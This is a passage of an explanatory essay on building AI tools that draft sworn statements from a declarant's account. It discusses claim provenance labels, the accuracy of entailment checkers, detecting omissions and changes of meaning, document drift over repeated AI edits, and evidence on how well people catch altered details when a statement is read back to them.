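It is better for the tool to take out an unsupported claim and put the point on the lawyer's list than to look for support. *RH-RAG* describes a loop that turns unsupported claims into search queries, fetches more evidence and has an AI revise the section. This makes sense for a report based on a large archive, but in an interview with the tenant, the equivalent of a search query would be a leading question about how her landlord knew.

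By default, the same system accepts a section once 80% of its claims have support. That standard is much too low for a sworn statement. A statement with 60 claims would pass even if six were invented, because the other 90% have support.

### Labelling during or after the writing

The five steps can check any finished draft, including a lawyer's edits as well as an AI's. But the checker has to guess which passage the drafter relied on, and may pick one that merely looks similar, such as the rent texts for the claim about what the landlord knew.

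The alternative is to choose the source passage before writing the sentence. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) was an early version of this approach, in which the chosen passages also served as the citations. These citations were far shorter than those in earlier methods, which cut the time people needed to check facts by almost half, with little effect on accuracy.

For the tenant, a tool would first select "I got home around six, maybe a bit later" and "My key didn't work", then write a sentence from those two passages alone. Neither passage contains a date, so "3 March" would have no source. But the model could still add something when joining them.

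Models can also label each sentence as they write it. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that drew on several documents. A model had to name the exact source sentence and state whether it was quoting, compressing or inferring. The score, out of 100, combines the share of the model's links that were right with the share of the correct links it found. GPT-5 scored 17.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.9. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 51.2, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. Quotations were again the easiest and inferences among the hardest. Finding the right sentence in a six-sentence account should be much easier than finding it in a stack of documents, but the results give little reason to trust a model's labels for its own work.

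*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 comparison of citing while writing and citing afterwards, which found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. A drafting tool can combine the two approaches by selecting the passages first, writing from them, and then running a separate check that ignores the labels the writing model supplied.

The number of sources matters too. In one system that Hirsch and colleagues examined, 62% of sampled sentences from AI summaries of several web pages contained a mistake. In another, which summarised one page at a time, 0.9% did. The systems used different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference, but the results favour drawing each sentence of a statement from one passage where possible. A sentence that combines the tenant's account, her rent texts and her tenancy agreement is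 harder to write correctly and harder for her to check.

### How well the checking works

A citation can lead to a real and relevant source that doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues tested the citations that 14 models put in research reports. With the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark on which accuracy ran from 78% to 94%, so the result depends heavily on the test. A label that links a sentence to the tenant's account is weak evidence that the account supports the sentence until someone compares them.

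Software can make that comparison, though not very reliably. The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims that people have marked as supported or unsupported by a given text. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.5% for their system, level with the best published result. *HalluGuard* (2025) had listed 77.6% for an openly available model, so the best score had risen by at most two points in a year.

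The rates at which a system accepts supported claims and catches unsupported ones are more useful than their average. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Two of the models it relies on each accepted about 89% and caught about 66% when used alone. The task gets harder when the text is a conversation, as an interview with a declarant would be. On one set of dialogue summaries, the combined system caught 58% of unsupported claims, while the two models caught 47% and 43%. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they have published its verdicts so that others can check the score.

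Smaller tests give similar results. Hirsch and colleagues' method, which also classifies the type of error, matched human judgments on 76% of 50 sentences. In *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026), two checkers each matched human judgments on 84% of 56 pairs of claims and evidence.

None of these tests used sworn statements. A short, plain account may be easier to check than a long article, though Hobbs and Hinson's system scored only 81% even on texts of fewer than 200 words. The mistakes they describe would also matter in testimony. Simple rules can make errors too. One rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. A crude version of that rule might reject "6 p.m." because the tenant said "six".

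### A worked example with 60 claims

Suppose a statement contains 60 claims, six of them unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims but wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. On average, it will catch 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag 54 × 0.05 = 2.7 of the others. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all six is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the checker would miss at least one unsupported claim in nearly half of such statements.

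Those rates are invented and better than the measured ones. With Hobbs and Hinson's figures, the same statement would come out like this:

| Checker | Caught, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 54 | Chance of catching all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates (90% and 5%) | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Their combined system, average | 4.6 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| One of its models alone, average | 4.0 | 5.9 | 0.09 |
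| Their combined system, dialogue summaries | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0.04 |

It is convenient to assume that the checker catches or misses each invention independently, but that is probably wrong. A drafting model that tends to add motives may produce six similar inventions, and a checker that misses one may miss them all. In the extreme case, the hypothetical checker would still catch 5.4 of the six on average, but it would flag all six 90% of the time and none of them the other 10%.

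A message such as "No problems found" would mislead the declarant, because a claim the tool didn't flag may still be invented. The tool should let her see the supporting passage for every claim, including those it accepts, and she still has to read the whole draft.

False alarms also do harm. Hobbs and Hinson warn that flagging true statements teaches people to ignore the checker, and at their system's average rates, about two-thirds of the flags in this example would be wrong. A nervous declarant might instead delete a true statement because it was flagged. Each flag should therefore appear beside the closest passage from her account, so that she can check whether the flag is wrong.

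### Whose words are in the transcript?

An entailment test compares one piece of text with another. If one of them is a transcript, some of its words may not be the declarant's.

Suppose a lawyer asks, "And he knew about your pills?" and the tenant replies, "They were inside." A draft that says "My landlord knew about my pills" closely matches words in the transcript, but those words are the lawyer's, and the tenant neither agreed nor disagreed. If Dana is in the room and remarks that the landlord has done this to other tenants, a checker could find support in the transcript for that claim too, as it could for speech the microphone picks up from a television.

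That last problem seems to have produced a Utah police report in which an officer turned into a frog. According to FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the report came from the Heber City police department, which was testing AI report-writing software in late 2025. A sergeant told the station that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated this account and credited FOX 13.

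The Park Record had published a different version. It reported that Heber City's police chief told the city council the story in late October. He had heard it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, another Utah city whose police had recently begun using such software. The chief recalled thinking the report read as if an officer had written it, until he reached the line about the frog and a magic book that granted wishes. He thought something like "Harry Potter" had been playing.

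The dates make West Jordan the more likely department. On 10 November Heber City was only about a week into its trial, so the chief seems to have told the story before the trial began. KSL's *AI revolution* confirms that West Jordan was testing Draft One. There could have been two incidents, but it's unlikely that both would involve a frog. In both versions, the software reported dialogue from a film as something that happened to the officer.

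An entailment check might not have caught this, because a line in the transcript about someone turning into a frog would have counted as support for the claim. Dialogue from a crime drama would have been more dangerous, since a human reader notices a frog at once but "He's got a knife" looks normal in a police report. Heber City went on to use the technology. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports that officers review the drafts and that the chief considers them better than what officers wrote before.

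The drafting tool should record who said each passage and count only the declarant's own words as support. It should keep a short answer such as "yes" attached to its question and show both in the label, so that a reader can see where the wording came from. If the tool can't tell who was speaking, it should treat the passage as someone else's until the declarant confirms it is hers. Clicking on a claim should play the recording from the moment the declarant said it. In FOX 13's demonstration, the software's report of a mock traffic stop came with timestamps, which would make this easy to build.

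Typing the account avoids most of these problems. But if the tenant pastes in her landlord's texts, his words also enter the record, so the tool should store them as a document.

### Should the court see the labels?

Provenance labels would add little for a judge reading a draft that is ready to sign, even though the judge can't otherwise see how it came about. An "inferred" label beside "I couldn't get to my pills" would show that the drafter had reached that conclusion. But by the time the draft is ready, the tenant should have answered a question about the pills, which gives the sentence a source, or the tool should have removed the sentence. Unsupported claims should be gone too. The remaining labels would mostly be "quoted" and "paraphrased", printed beside every line of a document that someone has to read quickly before a hearing.

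Filing the labels would also make them part of what she signs. She would be relying on the software's classification when she swore that a sentence was quoted, and the landlord's lawyer could question her about any label that was wrong. A judge might take "quoted" as a sign that a sentence is true, when it shows only that she said it.

The labels therefore belong in the working draft, and the tool should save the labelled version with the account. In the filed statement, ordinary phrases such as "Dana told me" or "my tenancy agreement names" can give the court the source information it needs. If a court requires the AI-written parts to be identified, a separate notice can list them using the authorship log.

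This leaves the judge relying on a process she can't see, which is a real drawback. But the tenant could at least produce the saved version if anyone challenged her statement, whereas the two witnesses in *Godwin* had no first drafts to show.

In England, using AI to mark one of the tenant's sentences as unsupported might count as influence under the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration, even if the AI writes none of the statement. Software can find exact quotations without AI, and a lawyer could label the rest by hand, which might take only a few minutes for a statement as short as the tenant's.

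## Showing what changed between the account and the draft

A tool can label every claim in a draft correctly and still miss that Dana is missing from it. Labels attach only to words in the draft, so they can't show if the drafter left out what Dana said. To find an omission, the tool has to start from the tenant's account and look for each part of it in the draft.

A comparison view sets the original account beside the draft. Checking the draft against the account shows what the drafter added, and checking in the other direction shows what the drafter dropped. Where a claim appears in both, the view shows whether the drafter changed it.

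Checking for omissions matters partly because instructions seem to control what models add better than what they remove. When van Nuenen told models to preserve an author's voice, they added fewer dramatic phrases but still removed many of the author's contractions and first-person words. Models also cut content as well as features of style, and often removed anecdotes and examples from the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied.

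### Changed words and changed meaning

Most people know word-level difference displays from tracked changes. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes the usual form, with deleted text crossed out in red and added text underlined in green. A common method finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order and marks everything else as deleted or added.

Suppose a tool has tidied the start of the tenant's account. Here, deleted words are struck out and added words are in bold:

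> I ~~got~~ **arrived** home **at** around six, **or** maybe a ~~bit~~ **little** later. My key ~~didn't~~ **did not** work. It **had** worked that morning, so ~~I think~~ they changed the lock that day.

The display shows the tenant seven changes. Six are harmless, but one restates her conclusion about the lock as fact. Nothing makes that change stand out, so after approving six trivial edits, she may well approve it too.

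Moving a sentence can hide a change to its wording. If the drafter moves "He'd texted me about the rent before" from the end of the account to the beginning, the display shows seven deleted words in one place and seven added words in another, although the sentence is the same. If the drafter also changes "texted" to "threatened", the display looks almost identical. The declarant would have to compare two sentences at opposite ends of the page to notice the new word.

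A meaning-level display splits both texts into claims, pairs each claim in the account with its counterpart in the draft, and compares the two. For the tidied passage, it would ideally show only one change: "You said you think they changed the lock that day. The draft says they did." It can also match different words with the same meaning. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, gives the example of replacing "conduct" with "performed". A word-level method may show this as an unrelated deletion and addition.

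Belem and colleagues used a similar method to measure changes in certainty across whole documents. They had a model find the counterpart of each claim and then judge which version sounded more certain. Comparing the two versions directly matters because older measures scored each text separately and gave almost everything a high score. The models they tested changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of the matched sentences in full radiology reports and 15% to 25% of the matched claims in academic abstracts. These figures are provisional because the researchers have not fully checked the document-level method against human judgments.

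A drafting tool should open with a list of changes in meaning and let the declarant switch to a display that marks every changed word. The word-level display is cluttered, but the list relies on an AI's judgment and can leave out a change that matters.

The two texts should also appear side by side. *SwissGov-RSD* (2025) is a collection of related documents in which people marked differences in meaning. When a passage appeared in only one document, they marked it there and marked nothing in the other. A comparison view has to do the same with Dana's remark, which appears only in the tenant's account.

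### Five kinds of change

A drafter can change an account in five ways. The table applies them to the tenant's poor draft, the sentence about 3 March:

| Kind of change | What the drafter did | In the poor draft |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Put in a claim the account doesn't contain | "3 March 2026", "my landlord", a second lock, "knowingly", "essential" |
| Dropped | Left out a claim | The key not working, the key working that morning, Dana's remark, the rent texts |
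| Strengthened | Made a claim firmer or more exact | "I think they changed the lock" became "had changed the locks", and "around six, maybe a bit later" became "approximately 6:00 p.m." |
| Weakened | Made a claim less firm or less exact | None, but "My key did not appear to work" would be an example |
| Source altered | Changed how the declarant seems to know something | "To find that" makes her conclusion about the lock sound like something she saw |

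One phrase can contain several changes. The view should list them separately, because the tenant might correct one and think she has fixed the whole sentence. If she replaces "my landlord" with "someone", the draft still contains the claim that she found a changed lock.

The five kinds don't cover emphasis, which a drafter can change just by moving the claim about the rent texts next to the claim about the lock. The view should therefore also show which claims have moved.

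### Two measures of fidelity

Two fractions describe how closely a draft follows an account:

- Support is the number of draft claims that the account supports, divided by all the claims in the draft.
- Retention is the number of account claims that the draft keeps, divided by all the claims in the account.

Support falls when a drafter adds things, and retention falls when a drafter drops them. Altering a claim lowers both.

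The results depend on how someone counts. This count splits both texts into single claims, as the labelling did, and treats each claim's hedge and source as part of it. An altered claim is neither supported nor kept. By these rules, the poor draft makes nine claims:

| Claim in the draft | Supported? |
|---|---|
| She returned home | Yes |
| It was 3 March 2026 | No |
| It was approximately 6:00 p.m. | No, she also said "maybe a bit later" |
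| Someone had changed the lock | No, she only thinks so |
| That person was her landlord | No |
| There was more than one lock | No |
| She couldn't get to her medication | Yes, it follows from the key and the pills |
| The medication was essential | No |
| Her landlord knew he was depriving her of it | No |

Her account makes eight:

| Claim in the account | Kept? |
|---|---|
| She got home | Yes |
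| It was around six, maybe a bit later | No, altered |
| Her key didn't work | No |
| It worked that morning | No |
| She thinks they changed the lock that day | No, altered |
| Dana said she saw a man with a drill | No |
| Her pills were inside | Yes, by implication |
| He had texted her about the rent before | No |

Support is 2/9, or 22%, and retention is 2/8, or 25%. Accepting "approximately 6:00 p.m." as close enough would raise support to 33% and retention to 38%.

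A draft can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a drafter copies the tenant's account word for word but leaves out Dana and the rent texts. Support is 100%, because she said everything in the draft, but retention is 75%. A drafter who copied her whole account and added three invented motives would have 100% retention but lower support.

Milne and colleagues published counts for 15 handwritten police statements, which give a rough human comparison. If wrongly recorded details are treated as neither supported nor kept, support is about 85% and retention about 78%. They counted details, which are smaller than claims, and some omissions may have been sensible.

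Even a high score can hide a serious change. In a statement with 60 claims, changing "Dana told me she saw a man with a drill" to "I saw a man with a drill" leaves both measures at 59/60, or 98%. Changing "around six" to "just after six" gives the same score, though it would probably matter much less. The tool should show the tenant the changes, most serious first, and leave the percentages to developers comparing tools.

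Ranking changes by seriousness requires written rules. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. When two models graded the importance of the same details without instructions, they agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Another pair with a written grading guide scored 0.66. In later checks, two clinicians' grades matched those made with the guide in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. A guide for sworn statements could give the highest grade to changes in who did something, what anyone knew or intended, and how the declarant knows what they state.

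### Finding what the draft left out

AI finds additions more easily than omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that penalised both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers instead inserted lines that did not belong, the three models they tested on this task scored at least 86, and nearly 100 on the poems.

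The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for a tenant whose draft omits only Dana. The researchers suspect that models miss omissions because the mechanism they use to relate parts of a text has nothing to act on where a line is absent. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a great deal, but a drafting tool can't do that unless it already knows where the gaps are. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Ordinary software can find a missing line at once if the rest of the text is unchanged, but the task is harder when a drafter has reworded everything.

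Fox and colleagues tested that harder case. They took accurate medical notes and removed, added or altered one fact. Eight versions of an AI checker then scored the notes against the transcripts. The checkers scored notes with an added or altered fact below the accurate version 79% to 94% of the time. They did so for notes with a missing fact only 50% to 63% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

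Rewording the instructions did not make the checkers reliably better at finding omissions. Having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. But the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of accurate notes. The other caught 25%, with fewer false alarms, and identified the missing fact. Both did badly when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note in another form. For example, a draft might omit "My pills were inside" but later mention that the tenant asked for her pills back.

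A drafting tool can list the claims before it writes anything, because it already stores each claim in the locked account with its hedge and source. After drafting, it can show the declarant each claim beside the matching sentence from the draft, with a blank where there is no match. The tenant's account has only eight claims, so she could check them herself. She may be better at it than the software, since doctors in another study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as they caught other errors.

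### Two early writing tools

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) introduced InkSync, an interface that tracks AI edits. It shows each suggested edit inside the document, with changed words coloured, for the writer to accept or dismiss. If an edit adds new information, InkSync displays a warning and offers web searches to check it. A separate audit screen later highlights the surviving text that came from the AI. Such tracking was needed because 17% of the 64 office workers the team surveyed said they copied a chatbot's revised document in full.

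In the team's first experiment, 52 people customised sales emails for an invented travel agency. About 15% of the emails written with conversational AI contained a major factual error, compared with 6% of the others. The second experiment had 35 participants and tested the warnings, with the AI deliberately making false suggestions about half the time:

| Help given | Share of false edits that people kept out or caught |
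|---|---|
| No warnings or searches | 23.4% |
| Warnings and searches | 43.5% |
| Warnings, searches and a later audit | 73% |

More than half of the false edits therefore got past people who had warnings. GPT-4's judgment of whether an edit added new information matched a human reviewer's in 97.5% of 200 cases, so detection was not the weak point. Such a warning would suit additions like "3 March" or "knowingly". But InkSync warns only about additions, so it could have cut Dana from the draft without triggering a warning.

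*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) presented HaLLMark, a tool that tracks who wrote what. It highlights AI-written text in orange, and writers can mark text that the AI influenced in green. It also links each passage to the request that produced it. Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat interface. AI-written text made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the others, although the writers asked the AI for help about equally often.

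Seeing the highlights seems to have made the writers more careful about using AI text, but two of them thought such a display might make some people nervous. The study was small, and it measured authorship rather than fidelity. Once a writer rewords AI text, HaLLMark counts it as the writer's own. Its highlights, like InkSync's warnings, cover only text that is still in the draft.

### How documents change over repeated edits

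Comparing only the first draft with the tenant's account won't protect the tenant if the tool keeps editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. They asked each model to make a complicated change and then, in a fresh session, to reverse it, so a perfect model would return the original document. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order.

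After 20 such edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about half. Many rounds left a document nearly intact, and about 80% of the total loss came from occasional rounds that ruined at least a tenth of it. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into it, which are harder to spot in a finished statement because nothing looks missing.

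These results probably overstate the danger for a tenant, because the edits were difficult restructuring tasks and the main experiment's documents were longer than most short affidavits. With documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.4 still preserved about 91% after 20 edits. Models are also improving quickly. In the main experiment, GPT-4o preserved 15%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72%.

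The tool should always compare the newest draft with the locked account. If it compares each version only with the previous one, "I think they changed the lock" can become "they seem to have changed the lock" in one edit and "they changed the lock" in the next, and neither edit looks drastic.

The tool should also check that an edit changed only what the declarant asked to change. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that edit Word documents, scores this separately from the requested change. A document passes only if the software finds no difference in the other content it checks. That standard suits a sworn statement. If the tenant asks for numbered paragraphs, the tool should reject any result that changes a word of her evidence.

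General similarity scores are a poor way to run these checks. Laban and colleagues found that such scores, including an AI judge's, explained at most a quarter of the variation in a measure they tailored to each field. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe leaves the text almost the same, as does deleting "I think" from a statement, but both edits change the meaning.

### Leaving things out properly

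The draft should rarely retain 100% of the account. Courts want relevant evidence, and some of what a person says in an interview doesn't belong in her statement. Fox and colleagues make the same point about medical notes, which can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation to stay concise. If the comparison view treated every omission as an error, the tenant would see a long list of warnings and might restore material that harms her case or breaks the court's rules.

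The view should therefore record who removed each claim and why. Suppose the tenant had also mentioned a bad day at work and something her lawyer told her:

| What she said | Who removed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd had an awful day at work" | The tenant | Irrelevant |
| "My lawyer says he needed a court order" | Her lawyer | Confidential legal advice |
| "Dana next door said she saw a man with a drill" | Her lawyer | Hearsay in this American court, so Dana will sign her own declaration |

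An AI can suggest leaving something out, but a person should decide. Until someone decides, the claim should stay on the list as unexplained. A tenant without a lawyer can judge that her day at work is irrelevant. She is less likely to know whether hearsay is admissible, so the tool should keep the part about Dana and suggest that the tenant get advice.

Removing a detail because "it hurts her case" needs more care than removing one for the other reasons. If the tenant said that her landlord had texted her to leave by the weekend, removing that while keeping "I didn't expect to be locked out" could make the statement misleading, even though every sentence is hers. The tool should refer such a removal to a lawyer.

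Removing one claim can also weaken another. Deleting "It worked that morning" makes "I think they changed the lock that day" look like a guess. The source field for that conclusion records the facts she reasoned from, so the tool can warn anyone who tries to delete one of them.

### The lack of a benchmark for sworn statements

No public benchmark appears to cover drafting affidavits or witness statements from a person's account. The closest ones cover other legal documents. *CaseGen* (2025) has models write defence statements, findings of fact, legal reasoning and judgments for Chinese cases. *PLawBench* (2026) is closer because models must write a complaint or defence from what a client has said, also under Chinese law.

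*PLawBench*'s instructions would be wrong for sworn evidence, however. They warn the model that the client's statements may contain errors, which is sensible for a lawyer's document. In a sworn statement, the drafter can question an apparent mistake but must not correct it for the declarant. The instructions also require 2,500 to 3,000 characters. The tenant's whole account is under 300, so a model could meet that requirement only by padding the account.

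*In With the Old* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a model can check a person's text against a form's requirements, ask for anything missing and write a complete version. The experiment tests whether the result satisfies the form, so a model could pass even if it rewrote the person's "I think" as a statement of fact.

A benchmark for sworn drafting would need recorded accounts, with their hedges and sources, and a way to score drafts for all five kinds of change. It would also need material that a drafter should leave out, so that a model couldn't get full marks by copying everything. A developer could start small by planting known changes in accurate drafts, including one that omits Dana, and counting how many the comparison view shows.

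## Reading the draft back before signing

A comparison view can show that the draft leaves out Dana, but only if the tenant looks at it. In a read-back, a lawyer, an official or the tool goes through the draft with the declarant, aloud or on screen, so she can correct it before signing.

A signature asserts that the statement is true, but the declarant can sign without reading it, so signing can't replace reading the draft back. A ticked box beside "I have read this statement" shows only that she ticked it. The question "Is this correct?" does require an answer, but that one answer has to cover every claim in the document, and she can finish only by saying "yes". In the police study by Milne and colleagues, all 15 witness statements contained errors, although the witnesses had signed them as accurate.

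### Read-back in court rules

English civil courts require a read-back when the person swearing an affidavit can't read it. Under Practice Direction 32, whoever administers the oath must certify that they read the affidavit to her, that she appeared to understand it, and that she signed it or made her mark in front of them. Without the certificate, the court can use the affidavit only if satisfied that someone read it to her and she appeared to understand it. For a witness statement, the certificate must also confirm that she approved the contents as accurate.

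The certificate mainly protects people from signing something they don't understand. It is less useful for catching errors, because the tenant could understand "I saw a man with a drill" without noticing that she never said it.

When a lawyer drafts in English for a declarant who speaks another language, an interpreter may read the draft back to her in that language and certify having done so. She then checks the interpreter's translation, not the draft. If the draft reads "they changed the lock" and the interpreter adds back the "I think" from her original account, she will approve wording that the draft doesn't contain. English civil courts reduce this risk by requiring a witness statement to be in the witness's own language.

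American depositions allow a slower review. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(e), the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript once it is ready, if she or a party asks before the deposition ends. She can sign a list of changes "in form or substance", with her reasons, and the court reporter attaches it to the transcript. Some courts let her reverse an answer, while others allow little beyond fixing the reporter's mistakes.

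A drafting tool could use a list of changes and reasons like the one used for depositions, which leaves the first answer in place. But a deposition witness is checking a record of her own words, while someone else may have written most of the sentences in a draft affidavit.

### Signing without reading

In 2010 several large American mortgage companies suspended foreclosures after employees admitted signing large numbers of affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. The employees swore that they had personal knowledge of each borrower's loan, often without appearing before the notary who certified the signature. Many of the borrowers were behind on their payments, but the employees had also sworn that the loans had been checked when nobody had checked them.

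A tick-box would not have stopped this, since someone paid to sign all day would have ticked the boxes too. Recording how long declarants took might have helped, because a declarant who confirms 60 claims in 20 seconds can't have read them.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes the family court case *Cornwall Council v M*, in which an independent social worker reported as an expert on the care of three children. After her first report, she told the court that she had used Microsoft Copilot to organise information and help with drafting, and that she had reviewed, amended and verified all the content. Two later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own wording. In court, she said that AI had generated the whole of one report from her notes, although the opinions were hers.

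The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes a judge who had no significant objection to a social worker using Copilot for transcription, spelling and grammar. But he took the comments left in her report as proof of inadequate human oversight, and he found its language markedly different from the way he had heard her speak. For these reasons, and because he also found her evidence lacking in rigour, he could not place significant weight on it.

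Copilot's comments were among the easiest errors to catch. One began by describing "this version" as about half the length, which was clearly not a social worker's view of a family, so a reader could catch it without remembering the case. An altered detail is much harder to spot, even for someone who reads every line.

### Missing changes to one's own statement

In three experiments reported in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) had participants watch a film of a man attacking a woman at a bus stop, type an account of what they had seen, and print it. The researchers then secretly changed up to four details in each person's file. For example, they changed a bystander's brown hair to red and had the attacker push the victim to the ground instead of into the bus stop.

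Participants later reread their statements as a reminder, and an interviewer asked them about ten details, including the altered ones. Afterwards, they learned from a questionnaire that some people's statements had been altered and answered whether they thought theirs had been.

| Delay before rereading | Participants | Details changed | Noticed while rereading or in the interview | Noticed in total, including on the questionnaire |
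|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 29 | 82 | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 108 | 75% | 88% |
| About a month | 32 | 78 | 37% | 54% |

Even within half an hour, people missed a quarter of the changes while reading and discussing them. If a draft contained four changes and the declarant had an independent 75% chance of noticing each one, she would catch all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

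The drop after a month is partly due to a different set of changes. The researchers replaced one detail with a subtler one, in which the bystanders walked away with their bicycles instead of riding them, and only 10% of participants who had that change noticed it. But even on the three details common to all the experiments, people did significantly worse after a month.

Participants had originally reported at least 97% of the altered details correctly, so poor memory of the film doesn't explain the misses. They wrongly suspected only 23 unaltered details across all three experiments. Because false alarms were this rare, the drafter should take a declarant seriously when she objects to a sentence.

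A read-back question can presuppose an error, just as a leading question can. The interviewer reminded participants that their statement described the victim as of normal weight, then asked them to estimate her weight in kilograms. Likewise, a tenant asked "You saw a man with a drill. How tall was he?" might give a height without correcting the error.

People may catch far fewer errors in a statement when they listen to it than when they read it. In an earlier experiment by Christianson and colleagues, which Sagana and colleagues describe, the experimenter made six changes while transcribing each person's account of a mock crime. The participants knew to look for mistakes. Those who read the statement aloud found 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found 15%. This is one experiment, but if the result holds more widely, people who depend on the certificate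 for those who can't read are getting the form of read-back least likely to catch errors.

In another study, van Bergen and colleagues found that people accepted entirely new details as well as altered ones. Participants detected 55% of the changes after a day and 27.5% after two weeks, and those who distrusted their own memories accepted more. People also missed changes in Sagana and colleagues' study, but its detection rates were higher. This may be because participants typed their own accounts, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

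Most of Sagana and colleagues' participants were students, and little depended on their answers. A tenant fighting to get back into her home has more reason to read carefully. But the participants were rereading their own prose with a few words changed, whereas an AI draft may reword everything. They also had no copy of the original for comparison. A drafting tool can give the declarant a copy of her original account, so she doesn't have to rely on memory alone.

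She may not think she needs it, though. *This is the person you selected* (2014) recounts an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants missed the swap and explained their "choice". When the researchers described the trick to them, the vast majority were confident they would have noticed it.

### When memory moves towards the draft

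A missed error can also change what the declarant remembers. In *Memory blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) showed people slideshows of crimes. Participants then answered questions about details in one experiment and picked a suspect from a line-up in another. The researchers showed them altered versions of their own answers and later tested them again. Most participants didn't notice the changes, and their memories shifted to match the altered answers.

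Cochran's master's thesis, *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (2015), describes an experiment of this kind with 180 students. They watched a slideshow about a stolen wallet and answered ten questions on 15-point scales. The experimenter then changed three of each student's answers by four points before showing the answers back to them. Half the students believed the answers were their own, and the others believed they came from another participant. Both groups' later answers moved towards the false ones, but the shift was smaller among students who thought the answers were their own. Cochran had predicted this difference, reasoning that people can recognise and resist a change to something they said themselves.

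An experiment with a symptom checklist, which Cochran reviews, also suggests that noticing an altered answer protects people from adopting it. The researchers raised two of each person's ratings and asked them to explain the symptoms. About 63% accepted both changes, and a week later they rated the altered symptoms higher than other symptoms on the list. People who had noticed a change did not. The two groups had started with similar ratings but might have differed in suggestibility, so noticing may not fully explain the result.

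These changes were small. Moving an answer four points along a scale is more like changing "around six" to "just after six" than inventing a motive, and the results can't show whether declarants would accept an added "knowingly" in the same way.

*(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes an Oregon murder case, *State v. Lawson*, that suggests how much can go wrong outside the laboratory. Someone shot a couple at a campsite and killed the husband. Two days later, his wife was medicated and unable to speak, and she couldn't pick Samuel Lawson out of a photo line-up. Police then asked her leading questions until she indicated that the gunman was a man she had seen earlier at the campsite. Over a month later, she didn't remember that interview, but after reviewing her answers from it, she came to remember Lawson as the gunman. At trial, she testified that she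 "always knew it was him". A jury convicted Lawson, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014 after an appeal.

Nobody can say how much of her certainty came from the review, since she had already been asked the leading questions. But the record was supposedly her own account, which would have made it persuasive.

If the declarant misses an error during the read-back, she can end up worse off than with no read-back, because she has been shown the error and asked to agree with it. This is another reason for the tool to remove unsupported claims, such as "knowingly", before she sees the draft.

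### A claim-by-claim protocol

The evidence suggests that the read-back should include questions about individual claims and not rely on the declarant to spot errors unaided. None of these studies tested the whole sequence below, and several steps are only inferred from their results.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hold the read-back within a day or two of the account | Tested in part: people noticed far fewer changes after a month, but about as many after 48 hours as after half an hour |
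| Tell her that the draft may contain mistakes | Weak: people named more changes once they knew alteration was possible, but listeners who were looking for errors still missed most |
| Start with claims labelled as inferred or altered | Reasoned: she is freshest at the start |
| Ask her to restate each of these claims before showing the text | Reasoned: she can't copy wording she hasn't seen |
| Show the sentence beside her original words and let her read it herself | Tested in part: reading beat listening, but those studies didn't show people the original |
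| Offer "yes", "no", "not sure" and "I never said that" with equal prominence | Reasoned |
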